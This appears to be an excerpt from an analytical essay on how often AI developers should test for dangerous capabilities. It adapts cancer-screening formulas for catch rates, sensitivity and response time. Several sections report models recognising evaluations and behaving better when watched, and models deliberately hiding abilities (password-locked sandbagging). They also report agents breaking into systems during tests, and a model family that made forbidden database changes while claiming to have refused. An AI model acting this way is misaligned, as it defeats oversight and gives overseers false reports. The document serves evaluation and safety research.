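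There seems to be no comparable doubling time for biological capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain the institute tested, but gives its eight-month figure only for "some areas". A developer could use the cyber rate as a cautious guess, though there is no strong reason to expect biological capabilities to improve at the same rate. A model writing exploits gets quick, automatic feedback, while a biology experiment may take weeks and require manual work.

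The developer would do better to measure its own rate by running the same biology tests on successive models. If one model can complete protocols that take an expert 3 hours, and a model from ten months later can complete 12-hour protocols, that is two doublings, so D is five months. A developer that relies on only two models should assume a wide margin of error.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

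The estimates so far assume smooth growth. If an ability can go from absent to dangerous between one model and the next, the average doubling time won't help much in deciding how often to test.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that language models often gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply. If dangerous capabilities emerge this way, tests on weaker models could give almost no warning.

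Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Of the apparently emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics that gave no credit for nearly right answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, the improvement was smooth. They also produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

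This finding helps with forecasting, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. An exploit that is 90% correct may not work at all, so something like the harsh metric applies to attackers. A model's skill can therefore improve gradually but become useful to a criminal suddenly. The 2023 paper gives developers a way to anticipate this, provided they score partial success.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on a task can bring out an ability at a smaller scale than it would otherwise appear. Snell and colleagues used this to predict emergence in models trained with up to four times as much compute. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points, and some runs improved smoothly while others improved suddenly. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a gradual change in the odds of success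 across runs can look like a sudden breakthrough in a single run. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't average results across runs.

Some apparent jumps also come from measuring too few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single leap at Claude Mythos. Once METR added internal models to the chart, the data no longer fit that pattern, and the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside evaluator who sees only released models could therefore mistake rapid growth for a jump. Testing more checkpoints would help distinguish the two.

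An overall index can hide a jump in one ability. On Epoch AI's index, which AECI adapts, the top score among models without reasoning training rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, in five steps of at most 2.7 points each. A model could have become much better at one dangerous task during that time without noticeably changing the average. Developers that use such an index to decide when to run slower tests still need separate indicators for cyber and biology.

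### Pass-or-fail and graded scores

How much warning a test gives depends heavily on whether it gives credit for partial success. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps that must all work. At the start of January, a model succeeds at each step 50% of the time, and each month's new version raises that rate by five percentage points. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

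| Start of month | Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 0.1% |
| March | 60% | 0.6% |
| May | 70% | 2.8% |
| July | 80% | 10.7% |
| September | 90% | 34.9% |
| October | 95% | 59.9% |

Suppose the developer sets its threshold at completing the attack half the time, which its models reach in late September. With a pass-or-fail score, testers who make twenty attempts in March will probably see twenty failures. In July they have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. If the window opens then, it lasts less than three months. A graded score that counts completed steps could show the same models improving by March, giving a window of nearly seven months.

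In the formula, the graded score lowers a and leaves b unchanged. It also causes more false alarms, since many models that can do some of the steps will never do all ten. The average can also overstate what a model can do. A model that performs nine steps perfectly and always fails the tenth scores 90% but can't carry out the attack.

Real failures cluster this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it helps to record each step separately. If a model fails only at the tenth step, one better tool or a little fine-tuning could take it from no successful attacks to reliable ones, without a gradual rise that the next round of tests could catch.

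## Estimating how often a test misses what is there

A nine-month window doesn't help if every test during those nine months misses the capability. To know how likely that is, a developer needs to estimate its tests' sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity directly would take a collection of models known to have dangerous capabilities, so that testers could count how many they find. Doctors eventually learn of most tumours they missed, but a developer that misses a capability sees the same result as it would for a harmless model.

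### Measuring sensitivity

One way to estimate how often a test misses an ability is to hide one in a model on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers know the full ability is there, so they can check whether testers without the password find it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often brought out the hidden ability.

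Suppose testers find the hidden ability in 16 of 20 such models. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Even if they found it in all 20, the true figure could be as low as 83%. The estimate is also probably too high, because an artificial lock may be easier to break than whatever hides a real capability.

A developer can also retest last year's models with this year's tools and count how many of the capabilities it now finds were in last year's results. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR,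 the company found a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The first search found three of four known incidents, or 75%. With only four cases, the confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. If both searches tended to miss the same kinds of incidents, the true figure is lower than 75%.

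Until a developer has measurements like these, it should plan with a range of sensitivities, since estimates vary widely even for mammography.

### Weak elicitation

A model often fails a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed when testers provide some. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's score depends on its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget, and that outsiders with better prompts and tools or a larger budget can get a higher score. It recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds, together with the test conditions.

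Models score higher on some benchmarks when they can use more computing power. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. Scores on a medical benchmark and a software engineering benchmark hardly changed.

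If a developer sets the threshold at 50% and tests on the smaller budget, a model that scores 45% passes as safe, although it would have scored 57% and crossed the threshold on the larger budget.

The cybersecurity results are more worrying. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, twenty times the limit UK AISI used to estimate how fast cyber capabilities are growing. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores on large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate their abilities more than it did for older models. A test repeated every year on the same budget may therefore become less sensitive each time.

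Feedback also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models learned after each attempt whether the answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Attackers get this kind of feedback too, so cyber tests should probably allow for it.

Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. When outside testers tried to measure Claude Fable 5's capabilities in June 2026, Anthropic's filters flagged some of their prompts. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that most evaluators then got a refusal, while those using Anthropic's own apps got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had to search the logs to discover the switch. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do for somebody who got past the filters.

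### Tests that are too easy or too few

Elicitation can't make up for a shortage of hard tests. When a model passes nearly every test in a suite, the suite is saturated, and testers can't tell whether the model is slightly or far better than the hardest task requires.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. But METR couldn't set an upper bound, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

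METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. This seems a reasonable way to reach a best guess, but it assumes the model is on trend, which a test for a dangerous jump is supposed to check. Five weeks later, Anthropic had the July models that METR thinks may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

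Other tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research automation have saturated. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate people, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests scored in the range of one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic said the test appeared saturated, which makes the score hard to interpret.

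Some test suites have no test for a given danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six widely used benchmarks by the capability they measure. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills and none on AI research, self-replication or evading human oversight. These are general benchmarks, and developers have specialised tests for some of these dangers. Still, even full marks on all six would not show whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

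Tests are likely to miss more when evaluators are short of time. METR said that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would have required more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Outside reviewers sometimes do no testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on the company's internal report, and called their own assessment relatively lightweight. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it has little chance of finding a capability that the company's own tests missed.

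### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, and it is fairly well established that models can recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguishes test prompts from real ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months.

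It is much less clear what models do with this knowledge. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company didn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

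Two studies from November 2026 point in different directions. One of them, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. For the previous version, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The study took a couple of days and tested only one artificial situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

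*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and misstating the purpose made them worse.

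These studies mostly concern how models choose to behave, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what they can do. A model that cheats less when watched may still try its hardest on a hacking exercise. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models act on their suspicions of being tested, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often a leading model hides an ability without being told to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models are aware of tests more often than the company believes. A developer therefore has good reason to lower its sensitivity estimate to allow for hidden abilities, but doesn't yet have a good basis for deciding by how much.

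Testers can partly check whether a model is holding back. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, which recovered many password-locked abilities, may also recover abilities that a model holds back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes another check, in which testers add random noise to the model. A model performing at its full ability gets steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that underperforms on purpose may improve, probably because the noise disrupts whatever causes the underperformance.

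### How sensitivity depends on the level of danger

So far, sensitivity has been a single number, but a test suite may detect mild dangers well and severe ones poorly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They arrange tests by the severity, y, of the danger each can detect. A function r(y) describes how good the tests are around each level of severity. It is high where there are many good tests and zero where there are none.

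An AI model has some true level of danger, yₜ, which the evaluators don't know. Their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. Bova and colleagues assume there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

The estimate ends up at or below a given level only if the tests miss everything between that level and the true one. To find the probability of this, divide the range into thin slices of width du. The tests miss a slice at level u with probability 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying these probabilities together for all the slices gives:

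F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to yₜ

If r is constant, the integral is r times the distance between the two levels. Suppose the threshold is at level 5, the AI model is at level 6, and r is 0.5. The probability that the evaluators place the model below the threshold is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the sensitivity is 39%. If r is 2 instead, the probability of a miss falls to e^(−2), or 14%, and the sensitivity rises to 86%.

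The table shows the sensitivity for AI models at different levels. In the last column, r is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, as might happen if the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests.

| True level (threshold at 5) | r = 2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 7 | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 78% | 50% |
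| 10 | Over 99% | 92% | 59% |

These values of r fit Bova and colleagues' results. When there are few tests above level 6, they find a 40% chance that evaluators still haven't noticed that the model has crossed the threshold by the time it reaches level 10. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested range, the chance of a miss rises above 80%.

The model suggests that tests just above the threshold are especially valuable, because they are the ones that can detect a crossing soon after it happens. But if evaluators concentrate their tests there and have few at lower levels, they can't see an AI model approaching the threshold, so they may set it too high or have no safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests of more severe dangers.

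They also explain why they couldn't estimate r for real evaluations. Apollo Research reported the percentage of responses that showed scheming, and METR reported pass rates on groups of tasks, but neither figure translates directly into a detection rate. Real tests also produce false alarms, and the rate of misses can change as models improve. To estimate r, evaluators would have to publish experiments on how well each test is calibrated. Since nobody yet has the numbers for an actual suite, the mathematics is most useful for comparing ways of allocating a testing budget.

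### What happens when money runs short

The hardest tests are usually the most expensive, so they are the obvious ones to cut. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated the effect of cutting them. The simulation tests an AI model every three months from 2025 to 2030, and the models' time horizon doubles every seven months. The threshold is a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days of nonstop human work, which is about seven 40-hour weeks.

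A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Using METR's data, Bova estimated that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run, so most of the money goes on the longest tasks. By Bova's formula, halving the budget of a suite that covers a wide range of task lengths roughly halves the maximum task length, for example from 32 days to about 16.

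Bova compared two ways of turning the results into a decision. One is a weighted score, which adds up the success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. It resembles the common practice of setting a threshold at some percentage of a benchmark. The other is METR's method of fitting a logistic curve to the results and reading off the time horizon. Both worked with close to a full budget. With a smaller budget, the weighted score detected the threshold crossing late, and often not at all during the simulated period. The fitted curve did not lag even after large budget cuts.

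A weighted score can fail when a suite loses its hardest tasks. Suppose a suite has five levels of task, worth 1 to 5 points. A model exactly at the capability threshold succeeds on 100%, 100%, 90%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the successive levels, for a score of 8.2, so the developer makes that the cutoff. If the developer later drops the top two levels to save money but keeps the same cutoff, the highest possible score is 6, and even a perfect model would look safe. A fitted curve has a better chance of catching a model at the threshold, because evaluators can see its success rate starting to drop on the third level and estimate where it would reach 50%.

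The curve may work less well outside the simulation. Bova's simulated models succeed and fail according to a logistic curve, so fitting one to their results is bound to work fairly well. The simulation also gives every model the same slope, but the slopes in METR's data vary a lot. If a real model did well on three-day tasks but couldn't do two-week tasks for some unrelated reason, the curve would overestimate it. It could also underestimate a model with a flatter slope. Fitting a curve doesn't work if the model passes every task the evaluators can afford, which is close to METR's position with Mythos 5.

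A seven-month doubling time is also too slow by the standards of late 2026. With a four-month doubling time, models improve by three quarters of a doubling between quarterly tests, instead of less than half. The simulation leaves out weak elicitation, which Bova hopes to add by measuring how results improve as testers spend more time on a model. Still, the advice to fit a curve seems sound for tests whose tasks have known human completion times. A developer that uses a weighted score instead should at least recalculate its threshold whenever it removes tasks.

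### Misses that repetition can't fix

Whether repeating a test helps catch a capability depends on why the test misses it. Repetition makes random misses less likely. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of attempts, a single attempt misses the ability 80% of the time, but six attempts all fail only 26% of the time.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured misses of this kind, though for harmful behaviour rather than capability. Khurdi had nine models do office tasks in a simulated company and recorded when they made damaging changes to its database, such as making a change without the required approval. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the main development group, among the combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run caused none 80% of the time.

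The most capable model caused damage on only one of the twenty tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time, and ten independent runs would miss it about 18% of the time. Eighteen runs would be needed to get the chance of a miss below 5%.

Other misses are shared, meaning that every run of the same test misses the same thing. One family of models in Khurdi's study sometimes made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Evaluators who read only the transcripts would count those runs as safe, however many they read. Comparing the database before and after a run reveals the change. Anthropic's first search for break-ins would have missed the fourth incident every time, because it did not cover the relevant transcripts. A suite with no biology tests will not find a biological capability. Models that recognise tests and hold back also cause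 shared misses.

Suppose that a fifth of dangerous capabilities are invisible to a developer's test suite, and that each round has an independent 75% chance of finding any of the others. One round finds 60% of all the capabilities. A developer that knows only this figure, and assumes that all its misses are random, will expect too much from further rounds:

| Rounds of tests | Expected if all misses are random | Actual, with a fifth invisible |
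|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% |

Testing more often cannot raise the catch rate above 80%. Bova and colleagues use a stricter model, which assumes that repeating a test the AI model has already failed will give the same result, so only new tests or a more capable AI model can change the estimate.

A developer can roughly estimate the mix of random and shared misses by first running the same suite twice on the same model. Any capability that only the second run finds was missed at random in the first. The developer can then give the model to a separate team with its own tasks, tools and scoring methods, and run the original suite several more times to see if it detects anything new that the team finds. If the suite keeps missing a capability, the miss was probably shared. This method is likely to underestimate shared misses, because two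 teams that use the same public benchmarks will miss many of the same capabilities.

In the example above, a fourth round of the same tests raises the catch rate by less than one percentage point. Spending the same money on a new suite that could find half of the invisible capabilities would raise it by ten points.

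## Calculating how often tests must run

A developer that has estimated the detectable window and its tests' sensitivity can calculate the catch rate of any testing schedule. The examples below mostly use a six-month window and a sensitivity of 70%. The window would be about six months if the ability of the developer's models doubled every four months and its threshold were three times the lowest level its tests can detect.

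### If every window had the same length

Suppose that every window lasts S months, the developer tests every Δ months, and the tests never miss anything. A window is equally likely to open at any point between two rounds. If S is at least as long as Δ, a round is certain to fall inside the window. If S is shorter, the developer finds the capability only when the window opens less than S months before the next round, which has a probability of S/Δ. The catch rate is therefore:

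catch rate = min(1, S/Δ)

Annual tests would catch half of the capabilities with six-month windows, and tests every six months would catch all of them.

Real tests miss some capabilities, so a developer usually needs more than one round per window. If each round has sensitivity β and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n rounds in the window finds the capability is 1 − (1 − β)^n. With a sensitivity of 70%, one round catches 70% of capabilities, two catch 91% and three catch 97%.

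### When windows vary

Windows vary in length, and screening researchers usually assume that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Under this assumption, the chance that an open window closes in the next week is the same however long it has been open. If the mean length is μ months, the probability that a window is still open t months after it opened is e^(−t/μ).

Many windows are then much shorter than the average. *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* points out that if bowel cancers are detectable for an average of two years before causing symptoms, 40% are detectable for less than a year. Likewise, if the windows for AI models average six months, 39% last less than three.

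To get the catch rate, first find the probability that a window is still open when the next round arrives. That round could be anywhere from 0 to Δ months away, and averaging e^(−t/μ) over those possibilities gives:

A = (μ/Δ)(1 − e^(−Δ/μ))

With perfect tests, A is the catch rate. With imperfect ones, the first round finds the capability with probability βA. If that round misses, which has a probability of 1 − β, the window stays open until the following round with probability e^(−Δ/μ), and the developer gets another chance. Each round therefore adds (1 − β)e^(−Δ/μ) times as much as the one before, and the sum of all the rounds is:

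catch rate = βA / (1 − (1 − β)e^(−Δ/μ))

*Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* (Duffy, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version that also allows for women who don't attend. It reduces to this one when everybody attends and the disease is rare.

For quarterly tests and a mean window of six months, Δ/μ is 0.5 and A is 0.787. The top of the fraction is 0.551 and the bottom is 0.818, so the catch rate is 67%. Other intervals give:

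| Interval | Catch rate with perfect tests | Catch rate with 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 43% | 32% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |
| 3 months | 79% | 67% |
| 1 month | 92% | 86% |
| Half a month | 96% | 93% |

When misses are random, sensitivity matters less as tests become more frequent, because a capability missed in one round is soon tested again. If every round instead misses the same fifth of capabilities, monthly tests catch 69% rather than 86%.

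Shows and Wu (2011), in *Inferences for the Lead Time in Breast Cancer Screening Trials*, used a longer method to calculate catch rates for women screened regularly from age 50 to 80. They took a sensitivity of 70% and a mean sojourn time of 2.5 years from the American trial of annual mammograms and breast examinations. They calculated that screening every 6, 12, 18 and 24 months would catch 83%, 72%, 63% and 55% of cancers, respectively. The shorter formula gives 84%, 72%, 63% and 56%.

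Their results for other trials show that a long window can make up for a less sensitive test. Annual screening caught 74% of cancers with inputs from a Canadian trial, where the sensitivity was 91% and the mean sojourn time was 1.9 years. It caught 82% with inputs from a trial in Edinburgh, where the sensitivity was 78% but the mean sojourn time was 4.3 years.

Programmes can also measure their catch rates directly by counting interval cancers. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* reports a catch rate of 65% for 2014. For bowel cancer, *Interval Cancers in a Population-Based Screening Program for Colorectal Cancer in Catalonia* cites rates of 42% to 62% for programmes using one kind of stool test and 71% to 86% for those using a more sensitive kind.

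### Why faster progress needs more frequent tests

The interval and the mean window appear in the formula only as the ratio Δ/μ. If AI progress doubles in speed and the mean window shrinks from six months to three, the catch rate of quarterly tests will fall from 67% to 50%, the rate six-monthly tests used to achieve. To get back to 67%, the developer has to test every six weeks. If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a developer that tests quarterly has to start testing every seven weeks to keep the same catch rate.

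The formula applies once testing has been running for a while, because the first round also finds what built up before testing began. NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?*, from a British trial of a cancer blood test, explains that a group's first screening picks up existing cancers, some already at a late stage, while later rounds mostly find newer ones.

An AI developer that introduces a new test suite should expect something similar. If windows have been opening at a steady rate and last six months on average, the developer will find about five times as many capabilities in the first round as in each later monthly round. Finding many capabilities in the first round is therefore weak evidence that the tests are frequent enough.

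### Leaving enough time to respond

The formula counts a capability as caught even if the developer finds it the day before the window closes, when there may be too little time left to respond. *The Preclinical Natural History of Serous Ovarian Cancer* deals with the same problem by counting a detection only if it comes before the tumour reaches an advanced stage. For an AI developer, the natural cutoff is one response time, R, before the window closes.

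With exponential windows the correction is easy. However long a window has already been open, the time it has left still averages μ, so the chance that it stays open for at least another R months is e^(−R/μ). This gives:

share caught early enough = catch rate × e^(−R/μ)

If the response takes two months and the mean window is six months, e^(−R/μ) is 0.72, so even a developer that tested continuously and never missed anything would have enough time to respond to only 72% of capabilities. Monthly tests with 70% sensitivity would catch 62% early enough, and quarterly tests with the same sensitivity would catch 48%.

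A developer in this position may gain more by responding faster than by testing more often. If it cut its response time from two months to two weeks, quarterly tests would catch 62% early enough. Switching to monthly tests would achieve the same improvement but require eight extra rounds a year. The developer could respond faster by building safeguards before it needs them, or by deciding in advance who can restrict a model and on what evidence.

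Response time also makes it harder for testing to keep up with faster progress. When the window halves, halving the interval between tests is enough only if the response time halves too, and there is no reason to expect that it will.

### Working backwards to an interval

In practice, the person setting a schedule often has to start from an acceptable risk of missing something and work back to an interval. This is easiest with a single window length that the developer is confident of getting, and it takes three steps:

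1. Subtract the response time from the window. A six-month window and a three-month response leave three months in which a test is still useful.
2. Find how many rounds keep the chance of a miss low enough. With 70% sensitivity, two independent rounds both miss 9% of the time and three all miss 2.7% of the time, so a developer that will accept a 5% chance needs three.
3. Divide the useful time by the number of rounds. Three rounds in three months means one a month.

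Changing one input at a time moves the answer a lot:

| Change | Useful time | Rounds needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 | 1 month |
| Window of 9 months | 6 months | 3 | 2 months |
| Window of 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 3 | 2 weeks |
| Window of 3 months | None | – | No schedule works |
| Response time of 1 month | 5 months | 3 | 7 weeks |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 3 months | 5 | 18 days |
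| Sensitivity of 90% | 3 months | 2 | 6 weeks |
| At most a 1% chance of a miss | 3 months | 4 | 3 weeks |

The window needs the most careful estimate. Shortening it by a quarter, from 6 months to 4.5, halves the interval between tests, because the response time is subtracted from the window and does not shrink with it. Estimates of AI progress have changed so much within a single year that a 25% error would not be surprising.

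The result also depends heavily on whether six months is the shortest window the developer expects or only the average. If every window lasts at least six months, the monthly schedule finds more than 97% of capabilities with at least three months left to respond. If window lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of six months, the schedule finds 86% of capabilities, but only 61% of those finds leave three months to respond, so the developer can respond in time to just 52% of all capabilities. One window in ten would close within 19 days of opening, which is too short for a three-month response however often the developer tests.

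A developer that plans around its average window will therefore be too late much more often than the three-step calculation suggests. Planning around a length that nearly all its windows exceed would be safer. If that length is shorter than the response time, testing more often won't help, and the developer has to respond faster or keep the window open longer.

### Which assumptions matter most

Nobody has measured how AI windows vary, so the exponential distribution is an assumption borrowed from medicine, where it isn't always accurate either. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, but *Breast cancer tumor growth estimated through mammography screening data* estimated that the sojourn time of breast tumours has a mean of 2.9 years and a standard deviation of 5.0 years.

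More variation in window length lowers the catch rate even when the average stays the same. If three fifths of AI windows average 2 months and the rest average 12, the overall mean is still 6 months, but quarterly tests catch 56% of capabilities instead of 67%.

The formula also assumes that a test is equally sensitive throughout the window. The same breast cancer study estimated that mammography finds 26% of tumours 5 mm across and 91% of tumours 10 mm across. AI tests may also be weakest just after a window opens. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the average detection lag is half a step of AI progress when the tests are good and one and a half steps when they are poor. If each step takes three months, the lag is six weeks with good tests and four and a half months with poor ones.

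This is a particular problem for the monthly schedule, because all three of its useful rounds come in the first half of the window. If those rounds had sensitivities of 30%, 50% and 70% instead of 70% each, the chance of missing the capability would rise from 2.7% to 10.5%.

In models of lung cancer screening, too, overestimating a test's sensitivity can lengthen the recommended interval. According to *The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations*, with realistic sensitivity, the drop in the most advanced cancers after a screening mostly wears off after a year. Assuming a perfect test makes the drop last two to five years, so the models are more likely to favour long gaps between screenings.

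A developer has more control over timing than over the formula's other assumptions. The formula assumes that windows open at random times, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that fixed schedules may not match when evaluations are most needed, and that predictable ones give developers time to prepare. With quarterly tests, the catch rate falls from 67% to 52% if windows always open just after a round, and rises to 86% if they always open just before one, which is as high as for monthly tests at random times. A developer that knows roughly when its models gain new abilities can therefore run far fewer tests for the same catch rate.

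### What studies of fast-growing cancers found

Cancer researchers have modelled how much less effective screening becomes when it is done less often. In *A general framework combining individual cancer models to project downstaging*, Lange, Gogebakan and colleagues (2023) projected how much a blood test for several cancers would reduce late-stage diagnoses if it were given three times, either one or two years apart.

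For pancreatic cancer, with a test that finds 70% of early tumours, the reduction was 52% with annual tests and 48% with tests every two years if tumours are detectable for an average of five years. If tumours are detectable for only two years, the reduction was 45% with annual tests and 30% with tests every two years. Lange and colleagues assumed these durations because nobody has reliable estimates for cancers without an established screening test.

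Rous, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of multi-cancer early detection test screening intervals*, got more optimistic results for a blood test called Galleri. For fast-growing tumours, annual tests reduced late-stage diagnoses by 49% and two-yearly tests by 39%. For even faster tumours, the reductions were 42% and 31%. GRAIL, which makes the test, funded the study. Two of the four authors work for GRAIL and own shares in it, and the other two are paid advisers.

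The study acknowledges that its assumptions are generous, including perfect attendance and perfectly accurate follow-up. It also took the test's sensitivity from people already diagnosed with cancer, and such figures can be much too high. Lange and colleagues mention that one multi-cancer test found 27% of cancers in actual screening, whereas an earlier study of diagnosed patients had put the median sensitivity across cancers at 70%.

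The NHS-Galleri trial has since tested the idea on about 142,000 volunteers in England. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that it missed its main goal, because stage 3 and stage 4 cancers combined were no less common in the group that had the blood test. About a third of people with cancer tested positive. But Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, said in an NHS-Galleri statement that stage 4 cancers fell by more than 20%, and that the effect grew stronger by the third year.

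The GRAIL-funded model describes a long-running programme under ideal conditions, so the trial doesn't directly refute it. But *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* modelled the trial itself and projected a reduction of only 6% to 23% in late-stage cancers over three years, which was much closer to the trial's result.

AI developers could easily make a similar mistake, for instance by measuring sensitivity only on artificially hidden abilities. If a developer believes its tests have a sensitivity of 70% but the true figure is 27%, quarterly tests catch 38% of capabilities instead of the expected 67%. A developer should probably distrust its calculated catch rate until it has some record of what its tests found and missed.

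### What frequent testing costs

Each additional round of testing per year raises the catch rate by less than the one before. With a six-month mean window and 70% sensitivity, going from two rounds a year to four adds 18 percentage points. Going from 4 to 12 adds another 19 points but takes eight extra rounds, and going from 12 to 24 adds only 6 points.

Rous and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of fast-growing tumours. Giving 50,000 tests a year prevented 68 deaths within five years of diagnosis, and doubling the number of tests prevented only 16 more.

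The most obvious drawback of frequent testing is the staff time it takes. If a bottleneck test takes two weeks, the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's usual range, running it monthly keeps a team busy for nearly half the year. The Forum suggests running full attack simulations only periodically, to judge the overall level of risk, instead of for each release.

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each round, quarterly tests have a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, and monthly tests have a 46% chance. If a developer's models gain one dangerous capability every two years, about 63% of the alarms from quarterly tests would be real, compared with 42% from monthly tests. Rous and colleagues report a similar drop, from 54% with screening every two years to 43% with annual screening.

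False alarms take time to investigate, and after several of them a team will find it easier to dismiss the next warning. Bova and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially when a deadline is close.

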